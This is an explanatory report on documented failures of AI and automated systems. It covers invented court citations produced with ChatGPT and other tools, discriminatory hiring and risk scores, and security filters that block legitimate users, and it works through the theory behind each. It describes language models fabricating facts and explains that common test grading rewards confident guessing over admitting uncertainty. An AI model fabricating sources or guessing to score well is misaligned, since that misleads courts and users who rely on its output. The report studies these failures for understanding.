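# Documented AI failures: fabricated content, discriminatory decisions and security tools that block legitimate activity

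## Three kinds of failure and how to read a case

Courts, employers, governments and websites now use artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler automated software for a lot of routine work, such as drafting documents, ranking applicants for jobs or benefits, and keeping attackers off computer networks. Software that writes can invent facts, software that ranks people can treat one group worse than another without good reason, and software that protects a network can block legitimate users. All three failures have happened in systems in everyday use. It is much harder to say how often they happen, partly because press reports use "AI" for very different kinds of systems.

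In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, a passenger who said a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight, filed a brief in a federal court in New York. It cited several judicial decisions that no court had issued. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) described the legal analysis in one of the invented decisions as "gibberish".

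In the second example, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 applied to teach English online to students in China, gave her real birth date and was automatically rejected. She applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. The EEOC (2022), which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination, alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted that iTutorGroup denied all the allegations. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on whether they were true.

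People blocked by a website leave less evidence. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects other firms' websites, described one case in a 2026 status notice, *Bot Manager Premier Issues*. On 10 June, Akamai reported that its filter for bots (automated visitors) was denying some legitimate users under a specific rule. It had a fix in place by 18:41 UTC that day. The notice doesn't include the number of users affected or the names of the sites.

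### How each system gets from input to output

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT writes one small piece of text at a time. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well which piece comes next. In use, the model takes the request, computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary (a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark), picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. No step in this process checks whether a statement is true, and theorists have given mathematical reasons to expect some errors from it. For example, the invented decision in Mata's brief, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had the names of real judges, a docket number and a citation in the correct form. But Castel found that the docket number belonged to a different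 case and the citation to yet another, and that one of the three judges sat on a different appeals court. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. The plainer term *fabrication* covers any content that a generative model presents as fact although it is false or has no source. Many products now use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software first searches for documents and the model then answers from them. The model still composes the answer piece by piece, however, and can misstate what is in the documents.

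A scoring system works on a record, such as a loan application, a criminal history or a health questionnaire. Its designers choose which entries count and what the score should predict, and they use past cases to weight each entry. The formula then turns a new record into a number, and someone picks the cut-off above which the number means refusal, an investigation or higher bail. Often this is the *deployer*, the person or organisation that uses the system on a real task, rather than the developer who built it. Discrimination can enter at any of these points. In law, *disparate treatment* means that a decision is based on a protected trait such as race, sex or age, as the EEOC alleged against iTutorGroup. *Disparate impact* means that a rule does not mention the trait but burdens one group more, without sufficient justification. It often works through a *proxy*, a variable that stands in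 for another, as a postcode can for ethnicity or medical spending for illness.

Security tools add one more step, which is turning the score into an action. *Bot scores*, published by Akamai's competitor Cloudflare, explains that each request to a website gets a score from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). The site's owner then writes a rule that acts on the score. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggests blocking requests that score 1 and giving those that score 2 to 29 a test that a legitimate visitor can pass. For pages meant only for browsers, it offers a stricter rule that blocks everything below 30 except known good bots. A person whose request scores 20 could therefore pass a test on one site and be blocked on another. Cloudflare produced the score in both cases, but the second site's owner decided to block the request. When a tool blocks, quarantines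 or locks out without a person approving the action, this is called *autonomous response*. AI companies run a similar automated filter in front of their own models, called a *misuse classifier*, which blocks or reroutes requests that look dangerous.

Vendors' figures on how well such a detector works are easy to misread without a few terms. Suppose 1,000 visits reach a site and 50 of them come from attackers. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that the detector is meant to catch, is 5%. The tool flags 60 visits, of which 40 are attacks. Its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. The other 20 are *false positives*, harmless visits that the tool flagged as harmful. The *false-positive rate* is the share of all harmless visits that were flagged, which is 20 out of 950, or about 2%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 2% even though a third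 of the visits its tool stopped were harmless.

### Four kinds of decision-maker

A *fixed rule* is an instruction that a person wrote, such as "if the applicant is a woman of 55 or older, reject." The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access to the code can read the reason. If the EEOC's account is right, the iTutorGroup software used such a rule. The agency presented the case as an example of why it had started an initiative on artificial intelligence, but the software it described did not need to learn anything.

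A *statistical score* adds up weighted facts about a case, using fixed weights that its designers estimated from past cases. The best-known example is COMPAS, which American courts used to predict whether a defendant would offend again. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident reports for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) recounts a 2016 finding by the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, a disparity that can arise without anyone writing a rule about race.

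A *learned model* also works from past data, but it finds its own combinations among many signals, and its makers often cannot briefly explain a particular result. The line between learned models and statistical scores is blurred, since both are formulas that designers fit to data, but learned models tend to be harder to interpret, and many keep changing. Cloudflare warns customers that scores can shift as its model retrains and advises them to review their rules periodically. A site could therefore block a visitor on Tuesday whom it admitted on Monday, although neither the visitor nor the site's owner had changed anything.

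A *generative model* produces new text, images or code, which someone may treat as a finding. The other three types of system produce a yes, a no or a number.

One product can contain several of these. Cloudflare's bot filter checks traffic against a database of known malicious fingerprints and also runs a learned model, and both feed the same score. A fault outside the model can also look like bad judgement by the model. Cloudflare (2025) explained that during an outage in November 2025, a faulty configuration file gave all traffic on its older system a bot score of zero. The remedy depends on which part failed. An employer can quickly delete a fixed rule, but a biased score needs new weights or a different target, or has to be retired. With a generative model, the deployer has to check every output, because one correct answer does not guarantee that the next will be correct. Newer systems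 do not reliably cause more harm. Hoffmann found that harm so far correlates only weakly with how capable a model is, and that many incidents involve systems built for a single purpose.

### Questions to put to any case

1. What exactly did the system output?
2. Who acted on it?
3. Who was harmed?
4. How did anyone find the error?
5. Would the same thing have happened without the system?

The Mata case shows why it helps to describe the output literally. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, first asked ChatGPT to argue a legal point, and it answered in general terms and cited no case law. It invented decisions only after he typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases". At that stage the decisions were just text on a screen and had harmed nobody.

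Two lawyers put the fabricated cases into a court filing. Schwartz wrote the brief, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it under penalty of perjury after reading it for style. Schwartz had looked for the full "Varghese" decision and failed to find it. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. His explanation closely fits *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, although Castel rejected parts of Schwartz's account and found that he had acted in bad faith. LoDuca made the more familiar mistake of trusting a colleague of more than 25 years.

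Automation bias can persist despite formal review. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that a testing company, ETS, used to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of immigrants to the United Kingdom. By her account, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have raised doubts about the software. ETS required two members of staff to agree before it classed a result as invalid. Reviewers classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid and the rest as questionable, and the British government relied on these results to cancel thousands of visas. Hoffmann reasonably infers the bias from the pattern of decisions, though it is not known whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices. Sometimes people doubt a system and still defer to it. In many American states, doctors who prescribe opioids must consult NarxCare, a program that scores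 patients for the risk of misuse. Some fear for their licences if they depart from its scores, and Hoffmann reports that patients with a legitimate need have gone without medicine as a result.

The person who used the system often suffers only part of the harm. Avianca paid lawyers to look for cases that did not exist, the court lost time, and Mata risked losing arguments that real precedents might have supported. Judge Castel also counted among those harmed the judges whose names appeared on opinions they never wrote.

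How an error came to light can indicate how many similar errors stay hidden. Avianca's lawyers searched for the citations because checking the other side's cases is part of their job, and within two weeks they had told the court that they could not locate most of them. The iTutorGroup applicant reapplied about a day later with identical details apart from the birth date, according to the complaint as reported by HR Dive, a trade publication, so the date was the most likely cause of her rejection. Most rejected applicants would never think of doing this. Deployers can miss errors too. When Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people, it miscalculated for more than 19% of them, and according to Hoffmann neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Security firms can also be slow to notice errors, even though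 they can see all the traffic. In Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026), a series of notices from May, the company traced a fault in two detection rules to 1 April and then concluded that it had begun earlier.

News coverage most often skips the fifth question. Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only if a direct link, which she calls the chain of harm, connects the system's behaviour to the damage. That is a sensible minimum, but such a link can exist even when the outcome would have been the same without the system. A clerk with written instructions to discard applications from women of 55 or older would also have rejected the iTutorGroup applicant, though more slowly. In Mata, the software probably made more of a difference, because lawyers often misread and miscite real cases, but Schwartz probably would not have written half a dozen fake judicial opinions himself. The lawyers'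 own conduct also contributed to what followed. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's challenge, but they waited until late May. Without a security filter, a legitimate visitor who is now blocked would get in, but so would the bots.

### What "realistic risk" can mean

People who call one of these failures a realistic risk may mean only that it can happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that, as Mata v. Avianca did for invented citations in court.

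They may instead mean that it happens often. One case, or even a hundred, is nearly worthless as evidence of that without a *denominator*, the total number of uses. Courts have recorded many more fabricated citations since 2023, but that growth could come from worse tools, more lawyers using them or more judges checking for them. Lists of *incidents*, reported events in which an AI or automated system caused or nearly caused harm, have the same problem. Hoffmann worked from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. She warns that it depends on journalism and so overrepresents events that attract attention.

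A failure's severity is separate from its frequency. A blocked web page usually delays someone by a few minutes, while a wrong finding of cheating can cause a person to lose the right to live in a country. The same error also does more damage when no person checks the output before it is used. *AI Safety Under Uncertainty* (2026), a work-in-progress survey of such failures, argues that AI agents, which carry out chains of actions on their own, can turn small errors into large ones by using a wrong output in their next steps.

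The cases also differ in how far the harm can be undone. Akamai could switch off its fault, but that did not help any visitor who had already missed a deadline that afternoon. A court can strike a false citation from the record. The harm to the iTutorGroup applicants is harder to undo because the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States by the time of the settlement, so it had no jobs to offer them. The EEOC said that the company must notify and interview them if it starts hiring there again. Until then, they have only the settlement money, an average of less than $1,825 each for more than 200 people.

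### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these failures comes in nine main types, each useful for something different. Theory can show that a whole class of systems must sometimes err, but the proofs rest on assumptions that a product on sale may not meet. Court records contain sworn testimony and documents that an opponent had every reason to challenge, but they cover only disputes that someone thought worth a lawsuit, and a settlement leaves the facts unresolved. A published correction is close to an admission of error, though errors that nobody notices are never corrected. Official and press inquiries can uncover internal documents and include interviews with the people affected, but they usually come years late and concern systems that had already caused a scandal. Vendors' incident reports are written by engineers who can see the logs, but the company chooses what to publish. Controlled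 tests measure an error rate under known conditions, which may differ from the conditions of use, and the models tested go out of date quickly. Data from systems in operation show how many cases were handled in total, which most other evidence does not, but the operator normally decides what counts as an error. Incident counts help identify what kinds of things go wrong but are a poor guide to how often. Surveys can reach people who were harmed and never complained, but they record only what those people remember and believe, and someone turned down by an algorithm may not know that one was used.

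## Why theory predicts these failures

All three failures can occur in software that works as its designers intended. A model trained only on accurate text can still generate false statements. A risk score that is equally reliable for two groups can wrongly flag far more people in one of them. If a detector clears 99.9% of harmless traffic, most of its alarms can still be false.

### Guessing at facts that follow no pattern

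A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining that produces a *base model*. Post-training then turns the base model into something like ChatGPT, largely by rewarding good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains fabrication separately for each stage. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

For pretraining, they compared writing statements with judging them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model itself serves as the judge: a statement passes if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that

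error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than |E|. For a person's birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor *calibration*, the gap between how often the statements that pass occur in the training text and how often the model writes them.

The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake, accepting falsehoods and rejecting truths. The judge accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of falsehoods accepted cannot exceed the total probability that the model gives to those accepted falsehoods. The judge rejects a truth only if the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less. If the model is calibrated, the share of truths rejected roughly equals the total probability that the model gives to all rejected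 statements, and nearly all of that probability is on falsehoods. The two shares add up to twice the judge's error rate, so apart from the small terms, twice that rate cannot exceed the model's own error rate.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, and docket numbers like the one ChatGPT invented in the Mata case are probably similar. Kalai and colleagues used a rule of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts the training text leaves out. Under this rule, the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same mix will be about people whose birthday the text never gave. A calibrated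 base model answers "I don't know" no more often than that answer appears in its training text, so it will get nearly all of those questions wrong.

The errors fall mainly on facts the models never saw, and models may correctly reproduce facts they saw once. The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the 20%. With 100 million training examples, these come to about two percentage points, plus any miscalibration, but with only a million they come to more than 12. Kalai and colleagues described a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is hardly higher than the share of facts seen once, so a better proof could not raise the bound by much.

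Several of their assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. They assume that the training text has no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the text contains. Relaxing any of these assumptions would probably increase errors. The assumption that the facts are arbitrary instead limits where the result applies. For example, the result doesn't cover spelling, which follows patterns, and models rarely misspell words.

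Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and loses nothing if wrong, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on one factual test. The model that almost never abstained got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the one that abstained about half the time got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the first model higher.

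One proposal is to state a confidence threshold in each question and set the penalty for errors accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose nine. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but a count of scoring rules gives only indirect support for the claim that existing tests are the main reason companies release models that guess.

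The obvious objection to this argument is that a model can decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues accept it. They conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, because a program with a database of answers and a calculator never fabricates if it responds "I don't know" to everything else. But few people would pay for a program that answers so little. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that abstaining on every question trivially prevents fabrication, which leaves the question of how much a system can answer correctly while still avoiding it.

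A model that abstains when unsure may withhold many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Calibration does not prevent this, because it holds only on average. If a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to identify the 40 wrong ones. Even with the best separation of right from wrong answers that Yona and colleagues found typical of realistic factual tests, the model would withhold about 28% of its correct answers. They would rather have models answer and express their doubt. That seems sensible, and a guess clearly labelled as a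 guess is arguably not a fabrication.

Theorists disagree about how much more data would help. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used an earlier version of the same framework to show that a model which produces statements absent from its training data will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. They conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate the problem. Their proof assumes that all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for sums, because a model that has learned to add can correctly add numbers that never appeared together in its training data. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that good enough data and a suitable algorithm would make errors vanishingly rare, though its proof does not show that anyone could assemble such data.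 The two results may well be compatible, since a model trained on more text has to go beyond that text on fewer questions.

Kalai and colleagues note that retrieval can supply missing facts but does not remove a model's incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) adds that even with perfect retrieval, a model may fail to resolve a conflict between two retrieved facts, or between a retrieved fact and what it learned in training.

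### Scores for groups with different base rates

The central result on discrimination needs no theory of learning, only counting. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it for scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but it holds for any score with a cut-off. For one group of people, let

- p be the base rate of reoffending;
- PPV (positive predictive value) be the precision of a high-risk flag;
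- FNR be the false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag;
- FPR be the false-positive rate among people who do not reoffend.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correctly flagged person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones, by the definition of precision. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives

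FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Now take two groups of 1,000 people and a score with a precision of 60% and a false-negative rate of 30% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

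Among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B, even though flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups. This is how ProPublica could call COMPAS biased on the first measure while its maker, Northpointe, could answer on the second that a high-risk label meant much the same for black and white defendants.

The designers can equalise the false-positive rates, but only by making the false-negative rates or the precision unequal. Suppose they want 20% in group A as well, which allows 100 wrong flags. If precision stays at 60%, those 100 wrong flags come with only 150 correct ones, so the score misses 350 of group A's 500 reoffenders, a false-negative rate of 70% against 30% in group B. If they can instead keep all 350 correct flags, precision in group A rises to 78% against 60% in group B, and a judge who knew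 this would have reason to take a flag on someone from group B less seriously.

Chouldechova summarises a related result that Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved for scores without a cut-off. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 reoffend. Reoffenders must have the same average score, x, in both groups, and everyone else must average y in both. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate p, the share who reoffend, so p = px + (1 − p)y. If the base rates differ, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives x − y = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every reoffender must then score 1 and everyone else 0.

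The conflict therefore disappears if the two groups have the same base rate or if prediction is perfect. Chouldechova's version also allows equal error rates when base rates are equal, and when precision is 100% neither group has any false positives. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in practice, but base rates of 30% and 31%, for example, would produce only a small gap.

Whether a gap in false-positive rates harms anyone depends on how the flag is used. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and all others the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the difference in false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With the rates in the table and penalties two years apart, members of group A who would not reoffend would serve over six months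 more on average than those in the other group. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, in which case a false positive may lead to a defendant receiving help he did not need.

The identity is not enough to excuse a biased system, though it is sometimes used that way. It takes the base rates as given, but officials usually know about arrests rather than offences. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the recorded base rates will differ even when the true ones do not. The identity also doesn't cover cases like the rule rejecting older applicants that the EEOC alleged iTutorGroup used. It does show that unequal error rates alone are weak evidence of a badly built score. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, so someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters in a given use.

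### Rare attacks and automatic blocks

Base rates cause a different problem in computer security, where the thing a detector looks for can be extremely rare. The standard version of the argument dates from 2000, when Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to alarms on a small computer network. If b is the base rate of attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, then

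precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a company's network produces 1,000,000 events, such as log-ins and file transfers, and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks raises 99 true alarms. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless events. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 99 out of roughly 1,100, or 9%.

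Catching more attacks barely improves precision, which would still be about 9% if the detector caught all 100. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. In Axelsson's own example, with two intrusions a day, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

He assumed the number of intrusions. Nobody had tested how many false alarms people tolerate in computer security, so he based his estimate on studies of power stations and factories. In the published tests he reviewed, several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his scenario, while the best came close to the required rate. He left open whether such results would hold outside the laboratory. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the formula also applies to their successors.

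A company can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the detector reacts, but it then misses more attacks. Axelsson illustrates the opposite error with a detector that calls anything with a large red nose a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. Suppose a stricter setting on the imaginary network catches only 70% of attacks but cuts the false-positive rate to 0.001%. It would give 70 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 88%. It would miss 29 more attacks but give about 990 fewer false alarms, so it is better only if a missed attack does less than about 34 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a hospital's patient records, a missed attack may do thousands of times more harm, provided that a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

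That proviso no longer holds once every alarm triggers a block. When a person reviews the alarms, the 1,000 false ones waste the reviewer's time, but users notice nothing. Axelsson expected reviewers to lose faith and start ignoring alarms, which is bad for security but spares legitimate users. With automatic blocking, no reviewer dismisses or ignores the false alarms, so about 1,000 harmless actions fail. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Automatic blocking can, however, stop an attack before a reviewer would have opened the alert.

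Small rates per event also add up for each user. Someone who generates 100 harmless events a day, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, has about a 10% chance of at least one block in a day and an 86% chance over 20 working days. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because behaviour that looked odd one day will often look odd the next. If so, fewer people are affected, but they are blocked repeatedly.

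The argument is weaker if the tool responds with something milder than a block. Cloudflare, for example, suggests a test for doubtful visitors, which lets most legitimate ones through after a short delay. The argument is also weaker when hostile traffic is common, as in a flood of automated log-in attempts. If bots produced half of the million events during such a flood, the same detector would stop 495,000 bot events and 500 legitimate ones, a precision of 99.9%. The legitimate users would still be locked out, but leaving the blocks on would be much easier to justify. A tool tuned during the flood could then perform badly on an ordinary day.

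### The numbers that theory does not supply

These results don't give a failure rate for a system in use. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to base models, whereas the public mostly uses post-trained ones, often connected to a search engine. Even for a base model, an outsider would need to know how many facts of the relevant kind appeared only once in the training text. Chouldechova's identity yields a false-positive rate only after someone has measured the other three quantities. They are hard to measure when a flag changes what happens next, because a defendant held in jail has no chance to show that he would not have reoffended. For a security tool, someone has to establish which blocked events were attacks, and a customer blocked by mistake may leave without reporting the error.

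The mathematics is even less useful for measuring harm. In Kalai and colleagues' framework, a wrong birthday in a quiz and an invented precedent in a court filing each count as one error. Chouldechova can calculate the harm in her sentencing example because she specifies the penalties herself. In the security example, 1,000 blocks might just force 1,000 page reloads, or one of them might stop a nurse from opening a patient's file.

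## Court records of fabricated citations

Invented court decisions are the best-documented kind of fabrication because briefs stay on file, anyone with a legal database can look up the cases they cite, and judges can question the lawyers who wrote them under oath. In Mata v. Avianca, the lawyers stood by decisions ChatGPT had invented even after Avianca and the court questioned them, and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, that Castel punished them for standing by the fake decisions as well as for citing them.

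Charlotin lists two cases that predate Mata. Brazil's highest electoral court fined a lawyer in April 2023 for a filing co-written with ChatGPT, and an Australian appeal from May 2023 cited fictitious authorities.

### Three filings in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

The most detailed record of a lawyer who kept filing false citations comes from the same New York court. Flycatcher, a toy company, sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement and other wrongs. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one of the sellers, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. Judge Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman two days later with a list of false citations. MacMull suspected that Feldman had used a language model, partly because the brief had two introductions that said much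 the same thing. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive research subscription and could not verify some of his cases. He then falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem, and MacMull reported it himself.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain. His response arrived a day late and compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria. It also attributed a sentence to the Mata decision that came from a law firm's article about Mata. Failla warned him in July that new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. In August he submitted another brief, which cited a nonexistent "Himmelstein v. Comcast". A real Himmelstein case addresses the point he was arguing, and he had cited it correctly earlier in the lawsuit.

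At a hearing that month, Failla said that a quarter of the cases in Feldman's first brief did not exist. Feldman corrected the figure to 14 out of 60. He testified that he had found cases through online searches, put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. He suggested that the review software had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe this and concluded that AI had invented the cases and Feldman had failed to verify them.

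To punish Feldman on her own initiative, Failla had to find bad faith. Even without proof that he knew the cases were fake, it was enough that he knew they probably were and avoided finding out. Before ending a case as a punishment, courts in her circuit also weigh the damage to others, whether there is a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected the errors and whether he is likely to repeat them. All of these counted against Feldman, and the pattern weighed most heavily. On 5 February 2026 Failla entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. A client is legally bound by its lawyer's acts, so Affable's remaining remedy is presumably a malpractice suit against Feldman, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out.

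On 9 October, Failla ordered Feldman himself to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs. According to the National Law Review (2026), she cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practises alone and could not easily pay.

### What makes a court lenient or severe

Less than two months after the default judgment, the federal appeals court in Chicago only admonished a lawyer for false citations in Dec v. Mullin. The lawyer represented Danuta Dec, a Polish immigrant challenging the refusal of a visa waiver, and her brief cited two cases and a quotation that do not exist. Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*, identifies the lawyer as a former chief federal immigration judge. The lawyer denied using AI and told the court that she had probably copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find.

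The opinion in *Danuta Dec v. Markwayne Mullin* (FindLaw) gives several reasons for leniency toward the lawyer. She took responsibility and apologised, and her errors were few. They mainly supported a legal standard that nobody disputed, so they could hardly have affected the result. For the same reasons, the judges found her denial that she had used AI plausible. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI, although someone else may have used it to write the brief she copied from.

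Candour seems to make the most difference. In LNU v. Blanche, another federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers who had blamed nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations on typing errors. The law firm Steptoe notes that the judges criticised the denials most harshly. In the New York case LeTennier, the lawyer defended papers with 23 fake citations by saying that 90% of his citations were accurate. He had filed many of the fakes after learning of the problem, and NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports a $5,000 penalty for that misconduct. By contrast, when a party in a New York bankruptcy case learned of its invented citations from an opponent, it reported them to the court itself and credited the opponent, according to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026).

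However, an apology does not guarantee a mild outcome. In a later case, the court that decided Dec imposed a $5,000 sanction on one lawyer and referred the matter to the Illinois disciplinary commission. It only admonished the lawyer who had written the brief, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). A New York magistrate judge put the usual range of fines at $1,500 to $5,000 in 2025, though Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that some courts asked for thousands more.

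Sanctions are a poor measure of how badly the software failed, because they depend so much on what people do after they are caught. Two lawyers could cite the same invented case, and one might only have to apologise while the other loses his licence.

### What the database counts

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. It covers rulings in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions at his discretion. In one Kansas case, the court had not determined whether the brief contained fabrications, but his own citation-checking software found two.

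*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Of 50 entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026, he credits ten to the same contributor. Without that person's referrals, the count for those two weeks might have been a fifth lower.

The total has grown very fast:

| Date | Cases listed |
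|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 10 July 2025 | 206 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The May 2026 figure comes directly from the database, and the November figure comes from Robert's interview with Charlotin. The others come from the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Michigan Public (2025), the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026) and *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*.

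In June 2026, the list held about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). American courts publish more of their records, so these figures cannot be used to rank countries by how often people file invented cases. A separate British list had reached 100 entries by October. Its compiler, the barrister Matthew Lee, warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that it includes suspected and disputed cases, and that an entry does not prove anyone used AI.

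The same doubt applies to many of Charlotin's entries. Of the 50 from January, only two name a tool, and both name ChatGPT. Six list the tool as unidentified, and the other 42 list it as "implied". An invented case with a plausible name and a well-formed citation is strong circumstantial evidence of a language model, but Dec shows how hard it can be to confirm where such a case came from.

### Who gets caught

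Most of the people recorded as using fabricated citations are not lawyers. Of the 50 January entries, 30 involve people representing themselves, 18 involve lawyers, one a prosecutor and one a judge. Lee's provisional figures for Britain are 64% self-represented and 18% lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. A headline such as Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) therefore misrepresents the database. Courts also treat people representing themselves more leniently than lawyers. Half of the 30 in January received a warning, and only two had to pay anything.

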